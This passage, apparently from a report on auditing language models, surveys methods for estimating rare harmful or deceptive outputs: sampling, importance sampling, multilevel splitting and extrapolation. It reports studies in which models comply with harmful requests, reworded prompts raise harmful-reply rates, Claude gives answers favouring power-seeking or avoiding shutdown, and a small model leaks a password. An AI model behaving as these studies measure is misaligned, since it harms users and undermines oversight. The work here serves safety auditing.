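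However, a causal test can't replace a measurement of sensitivity. A feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, while turning it up adds its decoder direction to the model's activations, so its effect on the model may not match what it detects. A feature might change the model's honesty when an auditor turns it up but never fire on a real lie, which would make it useless for monitoring. A feature could also fire on every lie without influencing whether the model lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports this kind of mismatch between detecting deception and controlling it.

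An auditor who only wants to count deceptive conversations can use a feature that detects lies without causing them. An auditor who plans to suppress deception by changing the feature needs evidence that the feature causes it, and also needs to check that the model still works afterwards. Some of the changes that DeLeeuw and colleagues made to features for the model's identity left it repeating itself incoherently, and a model in that state stops lying only because its output no longer makes sense.

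## Sampling experiments on model outputs: measuring rare behaviour directly

An auditor can estimate the probability of a behaviour without using features, by running the model many times and having a judge read the replies. The estimate then doesn't depend on whether the dictionary has a deception feature or on what that feature misses. But plain sampling takes 3 million runs without the behaviour to bound its rate at 1 in a million, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer.

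Which method works depends on where the rarity comes from. The overall rate is

rate = Σ P(x) × Q(x)

where P(x) is the probability that a user sends input x, Q(x) is the probability that the model responds to x with the behaviour, and the sum runs over all inputs. A rate of 1 in a million could mean that every input has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a deceptive reply. Running any single input several million times would then reveal it. It could also mean that one input in a million produces deception every time, in which case millions of runs on the other inputs would show nothing.

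### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of work at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They called the problem low-probability estimation and chose a task simple enough for them to know the right answers. A model reads a short string of random tokens and outputs the token with the highest score, or logit. The task is to estimate how often it outputs a particular target token. The same input always gives the same output, so all the randomness is in the inputs.

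They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal strings and unrelated English words. They drew each token independently of the others. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 10^9 and 1 in 10^5. They limited each estimation method to about 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce even the most common targets less than once on average.

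Two of their methods use importance sampling. One adjusts the probability of each token at each position:

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) × e^(s_i(x_i)/T)

Here p_i is the original probability of token x_i at position i, s_i estimates how much that token raises the target's logit, and T controls how strongly the method favours tokens with high s_i. Because the method treats positions separately, it can miss a target that depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being identical. The other method replaces s_i with the target's logit for the whole input, and samples inputs with a random walk that changes one token at a time.

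Both methods have to find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is hopeless, a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. A search would probably also fail if a model deceived users only after seeing a password that nobody could guess. Wu and Hilton therefore also wanted methods that don't need to find such inputs.

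### Recombining activations

Their main method of this kind is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It collects activation vectors from n random inputs, just before the model's last step turns them into logits, and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated. It then splits each vector into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b, and combines every a with every b:

estimate = (number of pairs for which a_i + b_j gives the target) / n²

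With 65,536 inputs, this makes 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

For example, suppose a behaviour needs two independent conditions, each of which holds for 1 input in 1,000. Among 10,000 inputs, about ten meet each condition and probably none meets both. But pairing every first half with every second half gives 100 million pairs, of which about 10 × 10 = 100 meet both conditions. This gives the correct rate of 1 in a million. The estimate is too low if the conditions tend to occur together and too high if they tend to exclude each other. Removing the correlation between a and b doesn't rule out these errors, because uncorrelated variables can still be dependent.

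The saving also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute. Wu and Hilton work this out for bell-shaped distributions. For a probability of 1 in 10^9, their formulas give the following:

| What the event depends on | Samples needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| One part only | 1 billion |
| Both, one weighted twice as heavily | 100,000 |
| Both equally | 32,000 |

To score the estimates, they used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate p̂ is

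p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

This is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. The averages over the eight kinds of input were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
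| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling, in which these events almost never appear. Importance sampling did best, but its estimates were still rough. A method whose estimates were always about 11 times too high, or always about a quarter of the true value, would have a loss of 1.48. Results also varied with the kind of input. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 on one kind and 2.08 on another. QLD improved only up to a point when given many more samples, and it remained worse than importance sampling, so Wu and Hilton attribute its poor performance to the independence assumption.

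### Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs to test multilevel splitting. This method reaches a rare event through a series of easier steps. If s is a score that measures how close the model is to the event, and L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of that score, then

P(event) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

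so a probability of 1 in 10^9 becomes nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each. Their version works on activation vectors instead of text:

1. Draw a population of vectors from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations.
2. Score each one by the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit.
3. Choose a level that some of the vectors reach, discard the others, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
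4. Move the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.
5. Repeat until the target has the highest logit, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

Unlike importance sampling, the method doesn't have to find a triggering text. For the rarest targets, importance sampling frequently found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero, which an auditor could easily misread as evidence of safety.

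Zero estimates also break the Itakura–Saito loss, which becomes infinite. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by fitting a curve to each method's estimates before scoring them, but fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real audit. Parulekar and Liu instead use the loss

∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

where the small number ε keeps the result finite when p̂ is zero. The exponent α sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Ignoring ε, underestimating and overestimating by the same factor cost the same when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss, under which a tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate only 1.4.

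The choice of α can change which method looks best. Suppose one method always overestimates by a factor of ten, while another overestimates by a factor of five half the time and underestimates by a factor of five the other half. The second has the lower mean squared error in the logarithm, but its average Itakura–Saito loss is 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the first.

Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal in their experiments. With symmetric penalties (α = 1.5), splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. They suggest that auditors looking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates. That seems reasonable for deciding what to investigate further, but QLD's estimate still isn't an upper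 bound. Its bias varies between targets and is largest for the rarest, so auditors can't correct for it by dividing by a constant.

Splitting's accuracy varied more from token to token than QLD's, and some of its estimates were far too low, especially on hexadecimal strings, because the fitted distribution had the wrong shape in its tails. The vectors splitting finds may not correspond to any text a user could type. The lowest true probabilities are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of 1 in 10^9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of 48 percent.

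These experiments were much simpler than an audit. The largest model had four layers, the inputs were random tokens, and the rare event was a single output token, which a developer could filter out. Deception usually takes many tokens and depends on what the model knows. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods, including Wu and Hilton's, for producing estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. An auditor who has to state an upper bound needs that guarantee.

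### Rare responses to one request

Chat models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get many different replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a single reply can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreak. They first generated one reply to each request by always choosing the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 replies to each at random. A language model judged whether each reply was harmful.

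| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, single reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests counted rises from 5 to about 232. A request counts in the last column if even one of its 10,000 replies is harmful, so this doesn't mean that the model gives harmful replies 74 percent of the time.

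With that many replies, the judge's mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one false alarm. The table suggests that the judge does better than this, because even if every flag for Olmo-3-7B were false, it would have wrongly flagged only about 2 replies in 100,000. If it is equally accurate on the other models, false alarms could affect at most about 18 percent of requests, so most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B is probably real.

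Drawing 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with a less safe variant of the same model serving as the proposal. Their estimates were similar in accuracy to those from 10,000 ordinary replies but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 replies would have only a 5 percent chance of including such an event.

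The comparison can't confirm the method at much lower rates. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 occurs about ten times in 10,000 replies, and the 95 percent interval then runs from 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000, there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 plain samples contain no such event, and the comparison left out requests for which that happened. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in 10^12 for Phi-4. At that level, nobody can tell whether the model almost never gives a harmful reply or the proposal rarely produces the kind the model would give.

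Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. These tests are closer to an audit for deception because the user isn't asking for anything harmful. But they used questions likely to bring out these behaviours, which would have been too rare on typical questions to check against plain sampling.

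### How much the wording matters

A precise estimate for one request may not predict the probability for similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the worst rewrite.

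Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate the effect, so their check with plain sampling is useful. They drew 100 replies to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 percent of the original requests and to 61 percent of the worst rewrites. The figures for Phi-4 were 5 and 31 percent.

A few inputs can account for most of the overall rate of harmful replies. Suppose the chance of a harmful reply is 1 in 10 million for nearly all requests, but 28 percent for one request in a million. Those rare requests would contribute nearly three times as much to the overall rate as all the others together. An auditor who estimated the rate for the common requests perfectly but never tested the rare ones would report about a quarter of the true rate.

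### Steering without a proposal model

Some newer methods for rare responses do not use a separate proposal distribution. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They use its internal representations to estimate which partial replies are more likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shift computation towards those. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies whole replies to a fixed prompt, but Angell and colleagues note that its experiments measured the readability of children's stories rather than safety failures.

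The ideal score for a partial reply is the probability that the event occurs if the model continues from there. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this probability is the rate the researcher is trying to estimate. Any practical method therefore has to approximate this score.

A deception feature could guide the search, and a judge would still decide whether the finished reply was deceptive. If the method weights each partial reply correctly, the estimate will be right on average even if the feature is a poor guide. But if the feature doesn't fire on some kind of lie, the search will probably miss that kind, just as it would with a proposal distribution that rarely produces it.

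### Learning which inputs cause failures

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also studies rare inputs, but with larger models and real questions. It varies the names and numbers in nine templates for school maths problems to make about 100,000 equally likely versions of each. To filter out random errors, the researchers draw several answers to each problem and count a failure only if the majority vote is wrong.

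The failures were concentrated on a few values. In one template, a certain fraction of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came when that fraction was 2/7. In a template about sugar and water, 86 percent of the failures of a Qwen maths model came when the ratio included exactly one cup of water, which led the model to convert unnecessarily between cups and teaspoons.

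The researchers used this pattern to build a proposal distribution with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw problems with all values equally likely, and record which ones the model fails.
2. For each blank in the template, raise the probability of the values that appear among the failures, using importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling.
3. Repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix the result with the original distribution (a defensive mixture) and use it for importance sampling.

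This method helped most with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. No other pair of model and template gained more than about 17-fold. Most gained more than twofold, and a few showed almost no gain. The 156-fold result used a majority vote over 16 answers. With a vote over four answers, the same model and template gained almost nothing, because random slips spread the failures across more problems.

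The method also needs failures to learn from, because the proposal doesn't change if the first round contains none. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, even the paper's largest rounds of 100,000 problems would have a 10 percent chance of containing a failure. The researchers left out pairs of model and template with too few failures. The rates they compare on one template are 0.025 to 0.061 percent, well above the 0.001 percent that "five nines" refers to. The method can measure a known kind of failure more precisely, but it won't help much in finding one that nobody has seen.

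An auditor would also have trouble checking the intervals. The researchers had a near-exact answer from a billion resampled results and reported only settings in which about 99 percent of the intervals contained it. An auditor wouldn't have that answer, so they couldn't tell which settings to trust.

### Testing a model through its public interface

Most of these methods need the model's weights or at least its token probabilities, which companies seldom share. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, which needs only prompts and replies, and tests it on ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

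RareTrap uses a second model, the surrogate, to define a distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve, and a fixed formula turns them into 40 tokens from the surrogate's vocabulary. Nearby sets of numbers tend to give similar prompts, so the method can move through the possible prompts in small steps. It then applies multilevel splitting. At each level, it keeps the 10% of prompts with the most extreme replies and searches near them for prompts with more extreme replies.

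The study covers two behaviours that waste computing, extremely long replies and extreme repetition. With 1,000 prompts per level, it needed between 200 and 3,700 runs for each estimate:

| Model and reasoning setting | Reply length | Estimated probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens or more | 2.3 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens or more | 3.4 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
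| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens or more | 1.3 percent | 1,900 |

For the first row, 3,700 runs of plain sampling would produce about one event. If the draws at each level were independent, splitting would give a relative standard error of about 17 percent. The real error is larger because many prompts at the later levels are closely related. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates for open models against plain sampling, and the average of five runs agreed with it each time. They don't claim accuracy for probabilities below the range they checked.

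Splitting works well here because reply length is a graded measure. A prompt that gets 2,000 tokens may be a step towards one that gets 20,000. Deception may not have such intermediate stages. If a model deceives only when it sees an exact password, a prompt with half the password may get an ordinary reply, which gives no sign that the search is getting closer.

### Whether the test inputs resemble real use

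These estimates indicate the rate that users would experience only if the test inputs resemble real ones. The studies' own results show how much the estimated rate depends on the inputs.

In RareTrap, changing only the surrogate shifted the estimates by up to about 60-fold. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of an extremely long reply was 55 percent with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9 percent with prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts, far more than would be expected in ordinary traffic. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their results as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

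The maths problems are a simpler example of the same dependence. If users never asked about the fraction 2/7, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on that template would fall by about 82 percent with no change to the model. If they asked about it ten times as often as the test did, the rate would rise roughly eightfold, again with the same model.

To get around this, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a test distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. If it gives each real input at least 1/k of the probability that input has in use, the rate of bad behaviour in use is at most k times the rate in the test. But k can be enormous. If tokens are drawn uniformly at random from their models' vocabulary, any particular 20-token message has a probability of about 1 in 10^94. A test would have to measure rates about that low to rule out bad behaviour on one common message.

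Prompts from the auditor's log are more realistic, since real users wrote them. The auditor can draw prompts from the log at random and estimate Q(x) for each by importance sampling over replies. Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed to detect a rare response, but not the number of prompts needed to find a rare input. If the auditor tests 3,000 prompts and all have a negligible chance of deception, up to 0.1 percent of prompts could still produce deception every time. The bound on the overall rate is therefore 0.1 percent, no matter how many replies the auditor draws for each prompt. Lowering it requires more prompts or a way to find the dangerous ones.

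### Estimating how often a feature fires

None of these studies estimated how often a feature crosses its threshold. The auditor doesn't need these methods for the feature in the running example, because 200 firings already give its rate to within about 14 percent. The methods could be more useful for a feature that never fired in the log, because the rule of three can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10^8 from a rate of 1 in 10^12.

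A feature would be easier to work with than an output in one respect, because an auditor with access to the model can measure how close each input came to making the feature fire. The activation itself is zero on nearly every input, so it can't guide a search, but the auditor can read the encoder's sum w · x + b before negative values are set to zero. That sum could replace the target token's logit in importance sampling or serve as the score for splitting.

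QLD in its usual form would gain nothing. It uses the direction that leads most directly to the event, which for a feature is the feature's own direction (after rescaling), so the event depends on only one part, as in the first row of the table of sample sizes. The auditor could split along a different direction, but the estimate would then rely on the two parts being independent at extreme values, where there is no data to check this. Splitting in activation space has a similar problem, since the result would depend mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

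The methods would also have to handle whole conversations. A feature can fire on any of 2,000 tokens, and its value at each one depends on all the tokens before it. A distribution fitted to activations at a single position doesn't capture this dependence. The auditor would need to generate conversations from a model of how users write, continue the ones in which w · x + b is highest, and keep track of their weights.

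Working with text would also let a judge check whether the conversations that made the feature fire were deceptive, which a judge can't do by reading activation vectors. The auditor could then weight those conversations to estimate the feature's precision as well as its firing rate. Estimating sensitivity would still require deceptive conversations that the auditor found without using the feature.

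## Extrapolation studies: forecasting rare behaviour from commoner behaviour

If a behaviour never appears in testing, counting gives only an upper bound on its rate. To estimate the rate by extrapolation, researchers measure how often events that are common enough to count occur, fit a trend and extend it to the rare behaviour. This takes far less data than waiting for the behaviour to appear, but the estimate is right only if the trend continues beyond the measured range.

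### Elicitation probability

A single reply either shows a behaviour or doesn't, so 1,000 clean replies look the same whether or not the model came close to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled reply to that query shows the behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will nearly always get a harmless reply, but it is much more worrying than one at 1 in 10^20.

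If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, researchers can calculate even a very small elicitation probability directly from the model's token probabilities. Otherwise, they have to sample many replies and count how many show the behaviour. An auditor interested in deception would have to use sampling, because a model can deceive in many different words.

The researchers forecast three things for a deployment of n queries: the highest elicitation probability among them, the share of queries above some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad reply. The chance of a bad reply is

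1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. This can be large even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63 percent.

### Why the highest values might follow a line

Suppose one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least p(n). An evaluation with 1,000 queries gives a fair estimate of p(100) and a rough one of p(1,000), but p(100,000) has to be extrapolated from the trend at smaller n.

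Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests what that trend might be. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions after suitable rescaling. Jones and colleagues assume the family called Gumbel, and apply it to a score rather than to the probability itself:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

This score is −3.8 when p is 10^−20, −2.2 when p is 1 in 10,000 and 0.4 when p is one half. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of draws above x is

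S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β) when x is large

Taking logarithms gives a straight line in x. The researchers therefore fit

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

to the ten highest scores in the evaluation by ordinary least squares. For an evaluation with m queries, S is 1/m at the highest score, 2/m at the next, and so on. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

They chose the Gumbel family by analogy with language model training. When developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so a similar pattern seemed plausible.

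The logarithm of the scores' tail probability may not follow a straight line in the range the auditor can see, even if the maximum score does tend towards a Gumbel distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, point out that the maximum of normally distributed scores tends towards a Gumbel distribution, yet the logarithm of the normal tail keeps bending downwards, roughly as −x²/2.

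### A forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 queries, and the fitted line puts p(100) at 1 in a million and p(1,000) at 1 in 10,000. On the ψ scale, each tenfold increase in queries adds the same amount, which means that it multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. Here the exponent goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is 2/3:

| Queries | Exponent of p(n) | p(n) |
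|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2 percent |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7 percent |

The auditor has never seen a query with an elicitation probability above about 1 in 10,000, but should expect one with a probability of around 1.7 percent in a deployment of 100,000 queries. This forecast isn't an upper bound, because the highest elicitation probability among n queries exceeds p(n) about 63 percent of the time, even when the line is exactly right.

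The forecast is also sensitive to the ten scores it is based on. If the line had given an exponent of −4.5 at 1,000 queries, the forecast would be 0.3 percent, and with an exponent of −3.5 it would be 6.4 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers split these into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets that did not overlap, then compared each forecast with what happened in the deployment set. They tested two Claude chat models and their base models.

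For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set, which amounts to assuming that −ln p follows a log-normal distribution. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
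| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better each time, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so the other 28 percent must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

Larger evaluation sets made the forecasts more accurate. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. Only one pair of sets that large fits into 100,000 queries, so that figure comes from at most 76 forecasts, one for each combination of substance and model. The longest extrapolations, from 100 queries to 90,000, cover almost three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 to a billion would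 cover six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest range they checked.

The log-normal fit came out too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line, partly because a bell curve falls off faster. A bell curve through the two points in the worked example would forecast 0.7 percent instead of 1.7. The more serious problem is probably that the bell curve is fitted to all 1,000 scores, most of them from ordinary queries, so it may not pass near the highest scores.

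A second set of experiments is closer to an audit for deception. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Many of these probabilities were already high in the evaluation set, which makes forecasting easy. When none in that set exceeded 50 percent, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28, respectively. A model's choice between two written options may also be weak evidence of what it does in open-ended work.

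They also estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling, usually with 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 when the highest probability in the evaluation set was reused as the forecast. This is encouraging, because an auditor looking for deception would have to work this way. But the method would be risky for rarer behaviour. If 1,000 queries all had an elicitation probability of 1 percent, about three of them would still produce at least five bad replies in 100 by chance. A line fitted to the ten highest estimates would then mostly reflect noise, and a judge's false alarms would add more.

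In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also suggests how the method can fail, since many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer would not predict the drop.

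### Where the forecast error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out why these forecasts miss. They split the difference between the forecast and the actual highest score in a deployment into four parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term remains even when the tail is perfectly straight, because the line depends on a few random scores. Apart from a scale factor, the term depends only on how many scores the researcher uses and how far the forecast extends. It is positive on average for almost any sensible choice of the two, including ten scores and a hundredfold extrapolation, so forecasts tend to be too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that about two thirds of their forecasts of the highest probability were not underestimates.

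The curvature term comes from the tail bending away from a straight line. If high scores thin out faster than the line implies, the forecast is even more likely to be too high, and if they thin out more slowly, the curvature offsets some of the rank term. The remainder is small for smooth tails of the Gumbel type but can be large for others, such as tails with a fixed maximum.

The occupancy term is the dangerous one, and it appears when the deployment contains a rare kind of failure that the evaluation set missed. The line then describes only the ordinary failures, so the forecast is likely to be too low. In one of their experiments, 1.5 tasks in 1,000 were of an especially hazardous kind. The evaluation set contained 0.15 of these on average and the deployment set about three, so there was an 86 percent chance that the evaluation set had none and a 95 percent chance that the deployment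 set had at least one.

It is hard to predict which term will dominate. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several scores, including reply length and toxicity, on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The shape of the tail varied greatly with both the score and the size of the evaluation set, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the usual bias as a safety margin.

### Training a model to fail predictably

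Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast works better. At each training step, they randomly split a pool of tasks into an evaluation set and a deployment set, fit the line to the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce

Σ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)²

The sum runs over the highest scores in the deployment set, and the weights wⱼ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. This is called the forecastability loss.

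Training a model only to make its failures predictable has a flaw, because the model can become predictable by failing more. In an illustrative run, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast chance of revealing the password on the worst prompt was 35 percent, and the actual chance was 93 percent. After training, both were about 98 percent, so the forecast was accurate but the model was more likely to reveal the password. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an update that would raise a task's risk.

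With that restriction, training Qwen3-0.6B on the password game reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold, which means the error itself fell about 8-fold. Training the model directly not to reveal passwords reduced the squared error less than 20-fold. In a small navigation game with traps, the two approaches reduced it about equally, by 14-fold and 15-fold.

Part of the gain can come from training that makes all the leak probabilities tiny and squeezes them closer together, which reduces the errors even if the tail is no straighter. On a harder set of password prompts, the main method reduced the squared error 185-fold, but after a correction for this squeezing, the error was about five times that of the untrained model. A gentler version, which limits how far the scores can move, reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on those prompts and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, and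 most of that gain remained after the correction.

The training pool also has to contain the rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum tested on passwords the model had not seen, but the attacks were the same kind as in training. A developer who doesn't know about a type of deception can't put it in the pool, so this training probably wouldn't make that deception easier to forecast. An auditor should also repeat checks on SAE features afterwards, since training changes the activations from which the features are computed.

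### Blending a model with a less safe variant

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, stay with one prompt and extrapolate across models. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, uses a less safe variant of the model, for which the bad behaviour is common. When choosing each token, it blends the two models' logits:

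blended logits = α × (original model's logits) + (1 − α) × (variant's logits)

At α = 0 this is the variant, and at α = 1 it is the original. The method then works as follows:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, sampling ten replies at each step, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
2. Turn back towards the original, sampling up to 100 replies at each step, until none comply.
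3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate against α, using the points below 50 percent.
4. Extend the line to α = 1.

For example, suppose that 10 percent of replies comply at α = 0.6 and 1 percent at α = 0.7. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by ten, so the forecast for the original model is 1 in 100,000. If each rate came from 100 replies, the second would rest on a single compliant reply. One more would double that rate and raise the forecast 16-fold. Using more points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The method also stops when no replies comply, so chance is likely to have inflated the rates at the last points it keeps.

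Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B with prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They took the prompts that drew no compliant reply in 100 and checked whether each method could predict which would draw at least one in 100,000. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. It also beat importance sampling, the method Angell and colleagues used for this kind of problem.

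The 30-fold saving is for sorting prompts into two groups. It doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate, because a method could sort the prompts perfectly even if every rate it estimated were a thousand times too high. The straight line is also an empirical regularity. Pernice and Aranguri observed it for this pair of models and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

The extrapolation could be wrong if the two models fail differently. A commenter on the post gives the example of a model that insults users. The variant often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon", while the original says "numbskull" once in a million replies and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Blending in more of the variant makes only "numbskull" more common, so extrapolating back to the original gives an insult rate of 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. Similarly, extrapolating from a variant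 that lies crudely could miss the original's subtler lies, a problem that importance sampling shares.

An audit could combine the two kinds of extrapolation. Blending could estimate each query's elicitation probability without thousands of replies, and the line through the top ten could then extend those estimates to more queries. The combination might not be accurate, because errors in the blended estimates would affect which ten queries are used to draw the line.

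### From weak firings to strong ones

An auditor could also try to forecast a rare feature's strong firings from its weak ones, which are usually more common. The auditor would count firings above several activation levels, fit a line to the logarithm of the counts, and extend it to a level that no conversation in the log has reached.

If the feature never fired, the auditor could use the encoder's sum w · x + b, which must exceed zero for the feature to fire. Suppose that in the log of 10 million conversations, this sum exceeds −4 in 1,000 conversations, −3 in 100 and −2 in 10. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of these counts gives an estimate of 0.1 conversations above zero, or a firing rate of 1 in 100 million. The rule of three alone gives an upper bound of 30 in 100 million.

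The studies here did not test extrapolation on SAE features, so the case for it rests on evidence from other quantities, some of which is discouraging. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the experiments with small language models, Hilton (2025) says that a bell curve fitted to the bulk of the logits did not describe their tails well. Jones and colleagues had a similar problem with their log-normal fit. If the method works at all, the auditor should probably fit only the highest values and check the forecast on a larger set of conversations, as Jones and colleagues did.

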